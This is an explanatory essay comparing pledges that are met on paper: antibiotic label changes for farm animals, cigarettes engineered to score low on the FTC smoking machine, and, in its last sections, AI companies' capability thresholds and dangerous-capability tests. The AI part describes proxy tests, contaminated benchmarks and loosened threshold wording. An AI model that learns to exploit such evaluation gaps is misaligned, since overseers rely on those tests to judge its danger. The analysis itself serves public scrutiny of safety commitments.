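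Pew and the Institute disagree partly because they applied different tests. Suppose a label allows 10 to 50 grams per ton for growth and 20 to 40 grams for prevention, with no time limit on either. Pew would count this as a full overlap, since every permitted prevention dose is also a permitted growth dose. The Institute could truthfully say that the doses are not the same.

That doesn't explain why the Institute found only 17 applications with both claims when Pew found overlapping doses in 83 products. The Institute must have defined the group more narrowly, perhaps by leaving out generic drugs and combination feeds, which repeat the original drugs' claims, or by counting fewer claims as prevention. The published figures don't show which.

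If the Institute's count is correct, a company couldn't simply delete "growth" and leave a prevention claim with identical instructions. Pew's count shows that farmers could still legally give animals nearly a quarter of the products at growth-promoting doses for their whole lives, but not that any farmer did. Laura Rogers, who ran Pew's campaign, said the analysis concerned gaps in the policy, not what companies would do.

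The Animal Health Institute also argued, in its *AHI Statement on Citizens Petition on Antibiotics*, that veterinarians couldn't order the drugs for growth "under the guise of prevention" because this would be illegal. But the law does little to prevent this. A veterinarian who orders an approved prevention dose for a herd at risk of the disease on the label has followed the law, even if the farmer mainly wants heavier pigs. To prove a violation, an inspector would have to show what the veterinarian and the farmer intended.

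### Labels with no limit on duration

Doses matter less if a farmer can give the drug for only a week, so in 2016 Pew Charitable Trusts examined how long labels would allow farmers to use medically important antibiotics once the growth claims were gone. Pew counted each combination of a drug application and a species as one label and included injections and other drugs outside Guidance 213, so its total of 389 labels is not comparable with the 287 products in the earlier review.

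Almost 30% of the labels had an open-ended or undefined duration, most often those for tylosin and the tetracyclines. Most of the others set a clear limit, nearly always under three weeks. For many of the open-ended labels, Pew found another label with a time limit for the same or a similar condition in the same species, which suggests that a limit was often feasible.

More than 140 labels fell short of FDA's own standards for judicious use in duration, dose or the reason for giving the drug. Over half of these had never carried a growth claim, so removing growth claims could not have fixed them. Companies also had no need to relabel much of the long-term use that critics objected to, because it had been approved as disease prevention or control for decades.

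### Did sales fall?

Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, according to Farm Forward's analysis of FDA data, so companies and farmers did more than change the drugs' stated purpose. If they had changed only that, sales should have stayed about level. Sales of some products should even have risen, since a pig farmer who moved from the growth dose range of chlortetracycline to the prevention range would have used more of it.

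Guidance 213 probably caused much of the fall in antibiotic sales, but not all of it. The fall came as the new labels took effect, but sales had peaked in 2015, before most of the label changes, and many chicken companies were giving up antibiotics in response to customers. Between 2016 and 2024, sales per kilogram of animal fell by 55% for chickens but only 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs. The same federal policy covered all three, so something else must explain much of the difference.

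The fall did not continue, and FDA describes sales from 2017 to 2023 as generally stable. CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024) gives the 2023 total as 6.1 million kilograms, which FDA (2024) put at 37% below the 2015 peak. The latest report, which 3tres3's *Spike in U.S. antimicrobial sales for food-producing animals in 2024* (2025) dates to 5 December 2025, shows that sales rose by 16% in 2024, to 27% below the peak. This increase reversed about a quarter of the reduction achieved by 2023.

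US meat production grew too little to explain the rise. It increased by less than 1%, according to *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026) by EWG, another campaign group. Antibiotic sales for chickens rose by 79%, but from such a low level that chickens still accounted for only 4% of the total. Turkeys are the clearest exception to the long-term fall. Farm Forward calculates that antibiotic sales per kilogram of turkey rose by 33% in 2024, to 14% above their 2016 level.

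A bad year for disease could have caused the 2024 rise in sales, so the rise does not show that growth promotion has returned. FDA notes that sales vary with animals' health needs and farming practices, and that drugs sold are not necessarily used.

The weight of antibiotics sold in any year is a poor guide to why they were used. Suppose one farm adds 50 grams of an antibiotic to each ton of feed and gives 100 tons to healthy pigs over several months. Another farm waits until pigs fall ill, then adds 400 grams per ton to 12.5 tons of feed for a short time. Sales figures record 5 kilograms for each farm. Totals that combine different drugs can also mislead, because a farmer who switches to a more potent drug buys fewer kilograms without necessarily treating fewer animals.

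Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Urges Improved Antibiotic Data Reporting* (2013) criticized FDA's sales reports for counting all disease prevention as "therapeutic" use, together with the treatment of sick animals. Once growth claims were removed from these drugs' labels, every remaining use counted as therapeutic. An FDA spokesperson acknowledged to Food Safety News in 2014 that the agency would need more detailed information from farms to verify compliance.

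The drug industry also disputes that the policy should be judged by whether sales fell. Carnevale says that its stated aims were to end growth promotion and require veterinary supervision, and "not to necessarily cause overall reductions in sales". By that standard, the companies kept their pledge in full. But the FDA wanted both changes to slow the development of resistance, and bacteria respond to the drug, the dose and the length of exposure regardless of the purpose on the label.

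### Limits on duration in the United States

The FDA accepted that open-ended use was a problem. In September 2016, before the growth claims had been removed, it asked for comments on how to set limits. It began funding studies in 2019 and published a concept paper in 2021, but did not finish its guidance until February 2026.

Old approvals account for some of the delay. FDA approved many of these drugs decades ago without requiring companies to work out how long farmers could give them, according to NCC Washington Report's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Defining Durations of Use* (2026). Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) identified 59 uses without a limit. For 15, FDA could take a limit from other drug applications. For 19, companies would have to supply new data or farmers could switch to an equivalent drug with a limit. For the other 25, no antibiotic with a defined duration addressed the same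 problem, so withdrawing the old drug could have left sick animals without an approved alternative.

FDA's new guidance, *Defining Durations of Use for Approved Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs* (2026), asks companies to put a typical duration and a maximum on each label. It closes some obvious loopholes. Companies should not set the limit as "feed until market weight" or as an age at which farmers would normally slaughter the animal. An instruction to stop before slaughter doesn't count as a limit either, so the tylosin and sulfamethazine label, which says to stop 15 days before, is not enough. That combination is among the more than 100 products in FDA's *List of Approved Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs Administered in the Feed* that lack a defined duration for at least one use.

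The guidance is voluntary, like its predecessor. FDA expects that companies can get revised labels approved within about three years. That would be early 2029, 12 years after the growth claims disappeared.

Keep Antibiotics Working, a coalition that campaigns against overuse, objected to the 2021 concept paper because it set no concrete limits and explicitly supported routine prevention in healthy animals. The final guidance only partly addresses the first objection, since it recommends a maximum for each use but doesn't oblige companies to set one. It doesn't address the second, because a farmer may still medicate healthy animals while they are at risk of a disease, which could be a long time in a crowded barn.

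### The European restriction on prevention

The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006, and since 28 January 2022 it has also restricted their use for disease prevention. Regulation 2019/6 prohibits farmers from using antibiotics routinely or to make up for poor hygiene, inadequate care or bad farm management. They may give antibiotics preventively only to an individual animal, in exceptional cases when the risk of infection is very high and the consequences are likely to be severe. A companion regulation bans preventive antibiotics in medicated feed.

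Under these rules, a farmer who gives up growth promotion can't legally put the same drug in the whole herd's feed and call it prevention. The farmer can still medicate a group once a veterinarian has diagnosed disease in some of the animals, provided the risk of spread is high and no suitable alternative exists. Someone could stretch this exception too, by using one sick pig to justify medicating a thousand healthy ones. But it requires at least one diagnosed infection, which an inspector can check more easily than a farmer's expectation of disease.

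### From "no antibiotics ever" to a narrower promise

American meat sellers have redefined their promises more visibly. Chicken sold as "no antibiotics ever" must come from birds that never received any antibiotic. The narrower claim, "no antibiotics important to human medicine", allows ionophores, a class of antibiotics that farmers use to control an intestinal parasite but doctors don't use. Tyson Foods, one of the largest American chicken producers, announced in 2023 that it would move its branded chicken from the first claim to the second. The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A did the same in 2024, saying it needed to secure enough chicken of the quality it wanted.

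Both companies revised their pledges openly, and they gave up fairly little if the aim was to protect human medicine. But the new wording sounds like the old, and it covers only medically important drugs, which made up 56% of all antibiotics sold for American food animals in 2023, according to CIDRAP. A customer who wanted meat from animals that didn't need routine medication could easily miss the difference.

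Some sellers don't keep even the claims they make. The US Department of Agriculture approves labels such as "raised without antibiotics" mainly by reviewing producers' paperwork. In August 2024 it reported finding antibiotic residues in about 20% of samples from cattle intended for that market. These cattle had received drugs that the claim ruled out, but the tests can't show whether anyone lied or whether treated animals got mixed in by mistake. The tests could also have missed cattle whose treatment had ended long enough before slaughter for the residues to clear. In response, the department strongly encouraged companies to test their animals and use independent certifiers, but required neither.

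## "Light" cigarettes and the machine test

From the late 1960s, cigarette makers sold cigarettes that gave steadily lower readings of tar and nicotine on a standard smoking machine, and they called many of them "light". Tar, the residue of the particles in smoke, contains many of the chemicals that cause cancer. The readings, known as machine yields, fell a long way, but smokers could get much more tar and nicotine from the new cigarettes than the machine did.

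### The test and the promise to print its results

In the 1950s American cigarette makers advertised tar figures from tests that were not comparable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising in the United States, ended this "tar derby" in 1960, when the industry agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine, according to *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history by Peeler, a member of the FTC's staff.

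The FTC reversed its policy in March 1966. By then the US Public Health Service thought that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful, and the FTC wanted smokers to be able to compare brands. It told the major manufacturers that they could state tar and nicotine figures if they supported them with a standard procedure called the Cambridge Filter method and did not claim or imply that a cigarette reduced or eliminated health hazards.

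The machine in this test takes a two-second puff of 35 ml once a minute until it has smoked the cigarette down to a set length. Accounts differ on where these settings came from. *Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O’Connor and Sweeney, 2001) traces them to tobacco industry researchers who picked them arbitrarily in the 1930s. Backinger’s 2007 Senate testimony for the National Cancer Institute, *Research Findings Concerning So-Called Low-Tar or “Light” Cigarettes*, says that a government tobacco chemist chose them as an average of the smoking he had observed.

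The FTC never claimed that the machine smoked like a person, and said in 1967 that no two people smoke the same way and that no one person always smokes the same way. It thought the test would still give a fair comparison, because anyone who smoked a 10 mg cigarette in the same way as a 20 mg one would take in half the tar. That reasoning doesn't apply to people who smoke the two differently.

In 1970 the FTC proposed a rule that would have required tar and nicotine figures in all cigarette advertising. It suspended the proposal soon afterwards, when five of the major manufacturers and three small ones agreed among themselves to print the figures voluntarily. They kept this pledge, but it only required them to publish the figures, not to reduce what smokers inhaled. The words "light" and "ultra-light" on their packs nevertheless implied that smokers would inhale less. Manufacturers generally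 called a cigarette "ultra-light" if it yielded up to about 5 or 6 mg of tar and "light" if it yielded up to 15 mg, but the FTC never defined either term.

### How the reading came down

The sales-weighted average tar yield of American cigarettes fell 44%, from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997. The average nicotine yield fell 34%, from 1.35 mg to 0.89 mg. Manufacturers used many techniques to lower yields, including denser filters and lighter tobacco, but three of these show most clearly how a cigarette can be designed for the machine test.

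The most important design feature was filter ventilation. Manufacturers made one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end. During a puff, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. Kozlowski and other researchers tested 32 American brands and found that this air made up between 0% and 83% of a puff. The idea may not have been cynical at first. A 1956 Philip Morris memo described ventilation as a "counter-attack" against health claims about smoking, because it reduced the solids and carbon monoxide in the smoke.

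Faster-burning paper lowers the reading because the machine puffs at a fixed rate of once a minute. It takes fewer puffs before the tobacco burns away, and the ones it misses are the last and strongest. A smoker can puff more often to make up for the faster burn. Between 1969 and 1974, the average number of puffs for twelve best-selling Canadian brands fell from 9.8 to 8.8, while their tar yield fell from 22 mg to 19 mg.

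The third technique left less tobacco for the machine to burn. The machine stops smoking a filtered cigarette 3 mm before the overwrap, the outer paper that covers the filter. If a manufacturer lengthens the overwrap to cover some of the tobacco, the machine leaves that tobacco unburned, but a smoker can still smoke it.

None of these changes requires a cigarette to contain less nicotine. The tobacco in American brands contained 10.2 mg of nicotine on average. Brands with a machine yield of 0.1 mg, about a ninth of the average yield in 1997, contained 8.7 to 11.2 mg. Across all the brands tested, those with lower yields had somewhat less nicotine in their tobacco, but the difference was far smaller than the difference in yields.

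The categories also gave manufacturers a reason to make very small changes. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that a company could move a cigarette into the "low tar" class by cutting its yield from 16 mg to 15 mg, with a negligible effect on health. According to Backinger, low-tar cigarettes went from 2.0% of the American market in 1967 to 83.5% in 2005.

### One puff

Suppose half of each puff from a cigarette is air from the filter holes. The volume drawn through the burning tobacco is:

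$$\text{smoke} = V \times (1 - d)$$

where $V$ is the size of the puff and $d$ is the share of it that is air. The machine takes 35 ml and draws 17.5 ml through the tobacco. Now suppose a smoker covers half the holes with their lips, which cuts the share of air to 25%, and takes a puff of 55 ml. The smoker draws about 41 ml through the tobacco, 2.4 times as much as the machine. The larger puff alone would give 27.5 ml, and covering the holes alone would give about 26 ml.

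This calculation assumes that covering half the holes halves the share of air in each puff, that this share stays the same however hard the smoker puffs, and that every millilitre drawn through the tobacco delivers the same amount of tar. In a real cigarette, a faster puff pulls in proportionally less air through the filter holes and makes the filter trap less of the tar, so a smoker who puffs hard may get more tar than the calculation predicts.

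The effect of covering the holes is less certain. In Canadian tests published by Rickert and others in 1983, covering half the holes raised the tar from light cigarettes by 38% and from ultra-lights by 63%. Industry scientists later found increases of 9% and 27%. The industry scientists used the standard 35 ml puff and Rickert's team used 48 ml, which may explain some of the difference. They also tested different cigarettes.

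The example also combines two habits that may not often go together. Most smokers of light cigarettes don't need to cover the holes, because a slightly bigger puff is enough. The puff needed to draw 35 ml through the tobacco is $35/(1-d)$, which gives these results for brands that Kozlowski and colleagues discuss:

| Cigarette | Share of puff that is air | Puff needed to match 35 ml of undiluted smoke |
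|---|---|---|
| Marlboro full flavour | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Lights | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Lights 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| The cigarette in the example | 50% | 70 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Smokers' puffs averaged 43 ml across 32 studies, so a Marlboro Lights smoker could make up for the ventilation with a puff of almost ordinary size. A Carlton smoker would need a 206 ml puff, which nobody can comfortably take. To get a normal amount of nicotine, that smoker has to cover the holes, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes.

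### How much smokers compensate

Smokers who switch to a low-yield cigarette tend to smoke it harder to get their usual nicotine. Researchers call this compensation. In one laboratory study of ten smokers, by Tobin and Sackner, the average puff was 52 ml from low-tar cigarettes and 39 ml from high-tar ones. The diluted smoke feels milder and the holes make the cigarette easier to draw on, so a smoker can take a larger puff without noticing extra effort.

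Puff size doesn't show how much a smoker absorbs, so researchers also use biomarkers, substances they can measure in the body. The two main ones in this early research were carbon monoxide in the breath and saliva levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

The carbon monoxide studies support the distinction between ordinary lights and the very lowest brands. Sweeney and Kozlowski found that covering the holes of a Marlboro Light made no difference to a smoker's carbon monoxide. In a later study, women smoked four brands rated at 1, 2, 5 and 8 mg of tar. Covering the holes with their lips raised their carbon monoxide by 239% with the 1 mg brand and 44% with the 2 mg brand, but not significantly with the other two. With the holes covered, all four brands gave them similar amounts of carbon monoxide, despite the eightfold difference in rated tar.

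In a study of people who had chosen 1 mg cigarettes themselves, those who covered the holes had enough cotinine to suggest that they had compensated fully. Other smokers of the lowest brands seem to need little nicotine and don't try to get more. Smokers can also compensate only partly. When five people smoked a 1 mg brand however they liked, they took bigger and more frequent puffs with the holes open than when researchers had taped them all shut, but still absorbed only about half as much carbon monoxide.

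Independent researchers and the industry disagreed about how often smokers cover the holes. The independent researchers examined tar stains on discarded filters and found signs of covering on 58% of ultra-lights and 53% of lights. Industry scientists said the stains were unreliable and looked for traces of saliva instead, which suggested that 15% of British smokers' filters had at least partly covered holes. That method can miss covering by dry lips or fingers. An average across brands also hides the smokers who are most affected. In a British American Tobacco study from Switzerland, smokers had put 43% of cigarettes of a 1 mg brand into their mouths past the holes, compared with 22% of a full-flavour brand.

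These experiments were small, and carbon monoxide is only an indirect guide to tar because it is a gas. They show that smokers can compensate easily and often do, but they can't give a reliable average for the whole population. The conclusion that light cigarettes offered little or no benefit depends on both these experiments and the evidence on disease.

### What happened to disease

In 2001 the National Cancer Institute published *Monograph 13*, a review of the evidence on low-yield cigarettes that includes Kozlowski and colleagues' chapter on design. The review drew on epidemiology, chemistry, studies of smoking behaviour and company documents, and found "no convincing evidence" that changes in cigarette design had led to an important decrease in the disease caused by smoking. Lung cancer had continued to increase among older smokers even as most of the market moved to lower-yield cigarettes.

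That trend would be weak evidence by itself, because lung cancer takes decades to develop and many of those older smokers had started on stronger cigarettes. A lack of convincing evidence for a benefit also doesn't prove there was none. Backinger goes a little further than the monograph's wording when she says that smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes do not reduce their risk of disease.

*Monograph 13* found that many smokers worried about their health switched to light cigarettes because they believed these were safer or a step towards quitting. Someone who would otherwise have quit was much worse off with a light cigarette, even if it delivered somewhat less tar than a regular one. Any benefit from these cigarettes would have had to be large to outweigh that harm. The monograph concluded that advertising for low-yield cigarettes might encourage people to start smoking and discourage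 them from stopping.

In the early 1980s, some epidemiological evidence suggested that falling tar levels might have reduced lung cancer deaths. The US Surgeon General's 1981 report reviewed this evidence but called the benefits of low-tar cigarettes minimal compared with those of quitting, and warned that the machine could seriously underestimate what some smokers took in.

### What the companies knew

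The companies had learned about compensation from their own research. In 1975 a Philip Morris researcher reported that the Marlboro smokers in a study had not reduced their intake when they smoked Marlboro Lights. In 1978 a British American Tobacco (BAT) scientist, D. E. Creighton, wrote that most habitual smokers compensate when they change to a lower-yield brand and that there was now enough evidence to challenge the health authorities' advice to switch.

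Some company scientists wanted to design cigarettes that gave a low reading on the machine but let a smoker get much more. They called these cigarettes "elastic" or "compensatable". A 1984 BAT document reads, "Irrespective of the ethics involved, we should develop alternative designs" that would let smokers take significantly more if they wished. It adds that the designs should not invite obvious criticism. An earlier BAT document contains the question, "should we 'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables?" The League Tables were published rankings of cigarettes by yield.

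Not all of these quotations show company decisions. The remark about league tables comes from a list of suggested discussion questions, which also includes whether smokers are entitled to expect less smoke from a cigarette with a lower rating. In a 1974 Philip Morris memo, the writer considered whether the company had a moral duty to tell the FTC that some smokers might be getting more tar than the rating. The writer thought it did not, because the federal health department already knew that smokers varied their intake and because published research showed that puffing patterns changed the yield.

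Outsiders did know something about compensation, as the memo claimed, but the companies knew more than they disclosed. When the FTC asked about it in 1983, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands replied that compensation was irrelevant to the test method. Lorillard said the data were very limited, though its own scientists had found a few years earlier that people took larger puffs from lower-tar cigarettes.

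The US Justice Department sued the major cigarette companies under an anti-racketeering law, and Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against them in August 2006 in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). She found that the companies had falsely marketed light cigarettes as less harmful "in order to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues", as quoted by an FTC commissioner in the Federal Register (2008). She also found that they had recognised internally that low-tar cigarettes were no less harmful, and that in dealing with health researchers and regulators they "did not disclose the full extent and depth of their knowledge" of compensation by smokers. According to CNN Money (2006), she wrote that they had distorted the truth about these cigarettes to discourage smokers from quitting.

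The rulings against Apple and Katjes over their carbon claims depended on how customers would understand an advertisement. Kessler's findings concerned what the tobacco companies knew and intended, so this case went well beyond a firm complying on paper while sincerely believing its own number. One of her findings seems stronger than the small biomarker studies alone could support. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' summary of the judgment, *Judge Kessler's Findings*, lists a finding that the companies publicly denied "that Compensation Is Nearly Complete", but compensation was complete for only some of the smokers in those studies.

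Kessler barred the companies from using words such as "light" and "mild" and ordered them to publish corrective statements, including one that low-tar cigarettes have no significant health benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Philip Morris and its parent, Altria, called the ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial". An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009.

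### The defence that this was the official method

The companies' main legal defence was that they had used the government's own test. Smokers in Maine had sued Altria and Philip Morris under a state law against unfair trade practices, arguing that the word "Lights" falsely suggested less harm. The companies told the Supreme Court that the FTC had mandated the test, required them to disclose the yields it measured, and authorised words such as "light" as shorthand for the results. They argued that federal law should therefore block the state claims.

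The US government supported the smokers, arguing in its brief that the FTC had never required companies to disclose yields and had never authorised "Lights", according to the FTC's *Altria Group, Inc., et al. v. Good, et al*. The 1966 guidance allowed only factual statements of yields and explicitly excluded health claims. On 15 December 2008 the court ruled five to four that federal law did not block the smokers' fraud claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009). The court did not decide whether "Lights" was deceptive.

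The government was right about what the FTC had formally required, but the companies' account had some basis. The FTC had chosen the method, run the laboratory for 20 years and sent the results to Congress. It had also proposed to compel the manufacturers to print the figures before they agreed to do so. A smoker who read "by FTC method" in an advertisement could reasonably assume that the government endorsed the number.

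The companies' defence of the test also depended on what they were selling. In 1981 the FTC rated Brown & Williamson's Barclay brand at 1 mg of tar. Barclay's filter had channels that stayed open in the machine, but rival companies complained that they collapsed or became blocked between a smoker's lips. The FTC revoked the rating and estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 mg. Brown & Williamson wanted to go on advertising 1 mg, and argued in court that the FTC's system was so flawed that it was deceptive. The judge rejected this because the FTC presented the system only as a way to compare cigarettes that a person smoked in the same way.

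The FTC was slow to act. It asked for evidence on compensation in 1983 but kept the method, partly because nobody agreed on a replacement. In 1987 it closed its laboratory to save money, and most testing passed to a laboratory run by the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, where an FTC contractor made unannounced inspections. When the FTC proposed changes to the test in 1997, the companies argued for keeping the existing version, and health agencies asked for a wider scientific review first.

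The FTC withdrew the 1966 guidance in November 2008. All four major domestic manufacturers objected that removing a standard more than 40 years old would confuse consumers, and Philip Morris warned that it could start a new tar derby. Lorillard suggested a disclaimer such as "results may vary". The FTC replied that the figures were "confusing at best" and likely to mislead people who expected less tar from a lower-rated cigarette. Companies could still publish the figures, but the FTC no longer assured them that using the test made the figures lawful, and it told them to stop implying that it endorsed the method. The figures then disappeared from packs and advertisements.

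### What smokers took "light" to mean

The companies have also said that "light" described a cigarette's taste. This is hard to reconcile with their argument in the Maine case that the word was shorthand for the machine results. But ventilated cigarettes do taste milder, so the word could describe the taste accurately and still mislead people about the danger.

Evidence from South Korea suggests that smokers associate smoothness with safety. In a telephone survey of 1,753 smokers in late 2010, a quarter believed that light cigarettes were less harmful, according to *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother*. By far the strongest predictor of this belief was thinking that light cigarettes felt smoother on the throat and chest. Smokers who thought so had about 45 times the odds of believing that light cigarettes were less harmful. A single survey can't show which belief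 came first, but taste is a poor defence of the label if a smoother cigarette seems safer to many smokers. Taste also depends partly on the label, since smokers have reported different tastes from identical cigarettes in different packs.

*What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, a systematic review of such labels on alcohol, food and tobacco, found three other studies that asked smokers which packs they would buy to reduce the risk to their health. The large majority picked packs marked "light", "mild" or "ultra light". They also thought those packs would make it easier to quit.

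By 2009 most American smokers rejected the idea that light cigarettes were less harmful. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, a national survey, found that 70% disagreed with it and 20% agreed, while 24% thought that people who smoked light cigarettes took in less tar. That 20% is still a lot of smokers, and people who reject the idea in a survey may still feel reassured by a pale pack and a mild taste.

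### From "light" to gold and silver

Since June 2010, American law has prohibited "light", "mild", "low" and similar words on cigarette packs and in advertising. Manufacturers replaced these words with colour names, often colours that smokers already associated with the products. Marlboro Lights, which came in a gold and white pack, became Marlboro Gold.

A cigarette maker that switched from "light" to "gold" obeyed the ban and could sell the same ventilated cigarette to the same people. The ban did not reduce the market share of the cigarettes formerly called light, so smokers evidently had little trouble finding their brand. Mistaken beliefs about the risks of these cigarettes also continued in the United States. Colours alone can convey such beliefs. For instance, smokers tend to think that cigarettes in red packs are more dangerous.

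Bans elsewhere have had more effect on smokers' beliefs, at least for a while. Thailand banned the words in 2007, and *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the “Light” Descriptor* found that fewer Thai smokers then believed light cigarettes were less harmful or smoother. The belief that they were less harmful fell fastest among people with lower incomes and less education. The systematic review of labels found two studies that followed smokers' beliefs before and after a national ban. Mistaken beliefs fell in both, but in one they later returned to their old level. None of these before-and-after comparisons can separate the effect of the ban from that of publicity or health campaigns at the same time.

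The Korean study suggests a plausible reason the beliefs might come back. Banning words doesn't remove the holes in the filter, so the cigarette still feels smoother and smokers can draw the same conclusion from the smoke.

### Why a tougher machine test doesn't solve the problem

Canada also has a more intense test, in which the machine takes a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds with all the filter holes covered. Firms therefore can't use ventilation, the simplest trick, to lower the reading. The test also produces higher figures, which are less likely to reassure people.

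But a test that covers every hole has the opposite bias. Many smokers leave some or all of the holes open, while the test treats a heavily ventilated cigarette as if it had no ventilation. Suppose two cigarettes are identical except that one has no ventilation and the other is 50% ventilated. Both smokers below take 40 ml puffs from the first and 60 ml puffs from the second, but one of them also covers half the holes.

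| Who or what takes the puff | Through the tobacco, no ventilation | Through the tobacco, 50% ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machine | 35 ml | 17.5 ml |
| Canadian intense test | 55 ml | 55 ml |
| Smoker who leaves the holes open | 40 ml | 30 ml |
| Smoker who covers half the holes | 40 ml | 45 ml |

Switching to the ventilated cigarette halves the smoke in each puff on the standard machine test but makes no difference on the intense test. One smoker actually gets a quarter less smoke and the other gets an eighth more. A setting halfway between the two tests would be wrong for both smokers, because they change how they smoke in response to the cigarette, while the machine's settings stay fixed.

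As Goodhart's law would predict, manufacturers could also design cigarettes for the new settings, just as they did for the old ones. The composition of smoke also changes with how intensely someone smokes. Rickert's team found that harder smoking produced more tar per milligram of nicotine, so even a correct nicotine figure could mislead people about the tar. Tobacco smoke contains more than 4,800 substances, and Backinger thinks it unlikely that any single machine test could meaningfully estimate people's exposure. She expects that comparing products would take a battery of tests. An expert group that advises the World Health Organization recommended keeping the standard test's figures off packs and out of advertisements.

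Machines are more useful for showing how much a cigarette's yield depends on how it is smoked. An R.J. Reynolds experiment compared two highly ventilated cigarettes, one with round holes in the filter and one with slots. Both yielded 0.11 mg of nicotine on the standard test. With a 50 ml puff every 30 seconds, the one with holes yielded 0.53 mg and the one with slots 0.67 mg. BAT's scientists used a similar comparison to check whether a new filter let smokers compensate for a low yield by taking larger puffs. They tested each cigarette with 35 ml and 50 ml puffs and looked for a yield that rose proportionally more than the puff size. A regulator could use the same method to find cigarettes that yield little on the standard test but disproportionately more when smoked harder, but it would still need measurements from smokers to learn how much they inhale.

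## How AI companies define and revise capability thresholds

Unlike cigarette makers, who used a test that a government agency had chosen, AI companies mostly choose their own tests for dangerous capabilities. They also decide which results would oblige them to act.

AI companies define capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A typical framework identifies capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. These can include monitoring, limits on who can use the model, or stronger security against theft.

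METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish such frameworks. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not published one. Nine of the 12 contain capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development.

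The commitments were voluntary, but some governments have since given the frameworks legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same. Both laws let the companies decide what their frameworks contain, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies.

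### From threat model to safeguard

A company takes five steps to get from identifying a harm it fears to adopting a safeguard against it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) show how much Google had to decide at each step when it assessed the risk of cyberattacks.

| Step | What Google did | What Google had to decide |
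|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Estimated what each stage of a major cyberattack costs and how far AI could reduce that cost | Which past attacks to study and which experts to ask |
| Capability threshold | Set "Cyber uplift level 1" at the point where a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm is severe |
| Proxy test | Gave the model hacking challenges, with an alert level below the threshold itself | Which challenges to use, how many attempts to allow and where to set the alert |
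| Judgement | Asked cybersecurity experts to review the results | How much weight to give the tests and other evidence |
| Safeguard | Kept protections in place as a precaution | Whether they reduce the risk enough |

Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI's do too. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models, reviews test results and recommends what to do. It uses "holistic judgment" as well as scores, so a high score doesn't automatically mean that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

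Some of this discretion is unavoidable. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist kill thousands of people, so companies have to use proxies, which can overstate or understate the danger. A model may answer every biology question correctly and still be little help in a laboratory. It may also fail a hacking test because the testers didn't give it the tools a determined attacker would. OpenAI therefore treats any single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

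### Why thresholds may need revising

The early thresholds were largely guesses about models that did not yet exist. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) that it had chosen conservative thresholds, that it wasn't clear how far they would translate into real harm, and that it expected to change them substantially. All 12 frameworks in METR's review provide for updates, so a company can revise a threshold without breaking its pledge. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risks "can be challenging".

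A test also becomes less useful once models solve nearly every problem in it, because it can no longer distinguish a model that has barely reached a dangerous level from one far beyond that level. A model may also have seen the problems and their solutions during training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material before, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

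When a test is no longer useful, a company has reason to replace it, but not necessarily to change the threshold. If the company changes both at about the same time, outsiders can't tell whether a model stayed below the threshold because of its abilities or because of the revision. The company could clarify this by assessing the same model under both the old and new rules.

### Google's cyber threshold and its new challenges

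Google changed the wording of Cyber uplift level 1 between February and September 2025.

| | February 2025 (version 2.0) | September 2025 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Can "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" | Provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" |
| How much is enough | "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

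The new wording isn't necessarily more lenient. A model that halves the cost of an attack many people want to carry out could add much more harm than one that cuts the cost tenfold for an attack hardly anyone wants to carry out. Google says its new method assesses the additional harm a model may cause in the real world, rather than mainly its capabilities in isolation.

But the new threshold is harder for outsiders to check. They could estimate a reduction in cost by comparing how long skilled hackers take with and without the model. To estimate expected harm, they would also have to guess the number of attackers, their aims and the damage they would do. Version 3.0 doesn't quantify "severe scale".

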